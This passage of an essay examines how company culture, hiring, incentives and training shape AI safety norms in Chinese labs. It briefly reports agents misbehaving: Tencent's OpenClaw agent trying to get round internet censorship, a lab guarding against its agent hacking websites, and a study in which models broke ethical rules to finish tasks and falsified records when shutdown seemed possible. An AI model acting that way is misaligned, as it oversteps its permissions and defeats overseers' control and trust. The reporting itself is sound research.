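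The promise of openness is easier to check. SemiAnalysis's count, described earlier, found published safety results for very few Chinese models. But many of the models it covered came out before December 2024, so the count doesn't show whether companies became more open after signing.

### One law, different companies

Companies under the same Chinese rules take different precautions, so the law does not settle how researchers should behave. Concordia's risk monitor, for example, found Tencent's models getting worse on biological risk while Alibaba's improved, and only some developers publish safety evaluations.

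Lingua Sinica reports that one company's team had built its own safety framework for agents, drawing on work by METR, an American evaluation group. The team's main problem was stopping the agent from hacking websites. Technicians at Moonshot, by contrast, called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when their company had so few chips.

Companies differ even on political content, which the government watches closely. In the Lingua Sinica writer's tests, models from Z.ai and Moonshot were more willing to discuss China's human rights record than models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The writer's hypothesis is that company culture and target markets explain this better than the regulator does. DeepSeek's answers became more restrictive after China's leaders endorsed the company and government services adopted its models. Officials may therefore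 be able to change a company's behaviour without changing the law.

Chinese law leaves employers some discretion, but the differences between them needn't come from their values. A company may lack the skill or chips to make a model safer. Foreign customers and regulators also matter, much more to some companies than to others. Wu and colleagues report that MiniMax earned 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue outside China, compared with 9.8 per cent for Z.ai.

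This discretion may not last. Someone told the Lingua Sinica writer that the internet regulator was leaving the industry fairly free for now. Companies seemed to assume they should do as much as possible before that changed.

### How a workplace changes what seems right

A company can influence its researchers' norms through the people it hires, the work it rewards and the behaviour colleagues treat as normal. The evidence on all three comes mostly from job adverts and short visits.

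Chinese AI companies hire many people with little or no experience. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading developers in 2026, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a large share of the core contributors were still students. For many of them, the company must be the first place where they see how professionals deal with a model that does something dangerous, so they can't compare its approach with other employers' as more experienced researchers could.

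There is little sign that companies choose recruits for their ethical views. Wu and colleagues found an Alibaba robotics advert that favoured applicants with a passion for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It may attract people who already want to build powerful systems quickly, but it is only one of 1,604 adverts.

Rewards probably matter more. Competition pressures companies to release agents quickly, according to Lingua Sinica. Its writer tested Tencent's version of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, inside the messaging app WeChat, and the agent tried to get past China's internet censorship to find information. The writer blames this on the rush to release. ByteDance staff with Doubao shares could also lose money if a safety problem delayed a successful product.

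The performance reviews that discourage permanent staff from taking on risky projects could also discourage them from doing difficult safety research. None of the large platforms appears to publish how it weighs safety in promotions. ByteDance's safety department could change what the company rewards, but it is too new to judge.

The third influence is what colleagues talk about. Lambert found that far fewer Chinese researchers than American ones had developed opinions on the long-term social risks of AI or wanted to influence them. "Their role is to build the best model," he writes. He also found them more willing to do unglamorous work and to let a colleague's idea replace their own. That could help safety, since much safety work is patient testing, but only if managers ask for the tests.

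A reader who claimed to work at one of the companies Lambert visited disagreed with his favourable view of this engineering culture. The reader wrote that concerns about society, politics and morality often lost out to an engineering mindset and to power. Some staff evidently hold strong views that they don't share with foreign visitors.

Companies may not have created these attitudes. Lambert first wrote that humility made researchers reluctant to discuss social questions. He later corrected the article to say they had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. In another comment on Interconnects, a reader blames narrow university courses, which leave ethical questions to other specialists.

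Suppose 30 per cent of new graduates think safety research is important, but only 10 per cent of a company's staff do. The company may have changed people's minds, or it may have hired mostly from the other 70 per cent. Asking the same recruits on their first day and again a year later would show which happened. Researchers have long done similar work inside companies, mainly through interviews and surveys. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 such studies and finds both progress and persistent problems.

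### What researchers say they worry about

Nobody seems to have published a survey of a broad sample of AI researchers in China about risk, openness and responsibility, or one that compares people trained only in China with those trained abroad. Claims that either group is more ethical therefore rest on anecdotes.

International surveys at least show what is normal in the field. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers around the world what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, before the first models that reason at length (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025), so opinions may have changed since.

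One Moonshot technician told the visitors that he worried more about jobs than about existential risk. By this measure his priorities were ordinary, so they are poor evidence that Chinese researchers are unusually careless.

Survey respondents gave only one main worry, however, and people who worry most about jobs can still want someone to study catastrophes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Calling safety research overrated is probably further from the international norm than worrying about jobs. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas might make people more concerned, or people who aren't concerned may not read about them.

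In conversations with Lingua Sinica's writer, technical staff said that releasing models openly was useful for their research, while policy and communications staff talked about it more as an ideal. One Chinese policy expert said people in the field were concerned that any individual could now drive progress in frontier models. Asked whether open release was a concern, the expert paused and said no, because it helped poorer countries develop. That answer matched the government's position, so it is hard to know whether the expert also believed it.

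The survey of 313 organisations shows only what employers teach about responsibility. Over 30 per cent of the companies had never held ethics training. Across all the organisations, training was mainly talks and reading official documents, with little practice on realistic cases. A researcher could attend every session and still not know what to do if a manager wanted to release a model that had failed a test.

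### Does it matter where researchers trained?

More Chinese researchers now train at home, but they can still read foreign work on safety, and many do. ChinAI describes a 2025 report on AI safety by authors from CAICT, AIIA and two ministries. The report cites a German research centre's work on jailbreaks, an international list of weaknesses in language models and Stanford's AI Index. One developer told Lingua Sinica that foreign evaluators were more reliable than Chinese benchmarks.

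Researchers in China also contribute to this work. Concordia AI describes a 2026 paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that tested whether AI agents would break ethical rules to finish a task. Eight of the ten leading models misbehaved in more than 65 per cent of cases, and better reasoning didn't reduce the problem. Some models falsified records when shutdown seemed possible.

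Researchers are more likely to learn when to object to a release, and what happens to people who do, from a supervisor or from friends at other companies than from reading about a test. China's travel limits and the dispute over NeurIPS could reduce that kind of contact even if every paper remains available. Unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts on AI risk have continued, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, but they reach far fewer people than a conference.

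There is no good reason to assume that foreign training produces better ethics. Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, yet its technicians called safety research overrated. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua, signed the Seoul commitments and has shared more about its risk assessments than most developers. Two companies prove very little, and a founder's education isn't the same as the staff's, but these examples are the opposite of what one would expect if safety norms came mainly from American universities.

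Competition also shapes norms at American companies, so they don't offer a neutral standard. Singer reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Donald Trump that "America must win the AI war". Anthropic's weaker pause commitments, mentioned earlier, may be another example. A Chinese graduate who spends five years at an American AI company may learn good ways to test a model, but may also learn to tolerate rushed releases.

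Lambert noticed one difference that could matter for safety. He says China lacks the popular podcasts and other media that turn AI scientists into public figures. American researchers with large followings can be vain and difficult to manage, but they can also criticise an employer in public and expect people to listen. A young engineer at ByteDance has no comparable audience, wherever they studied.
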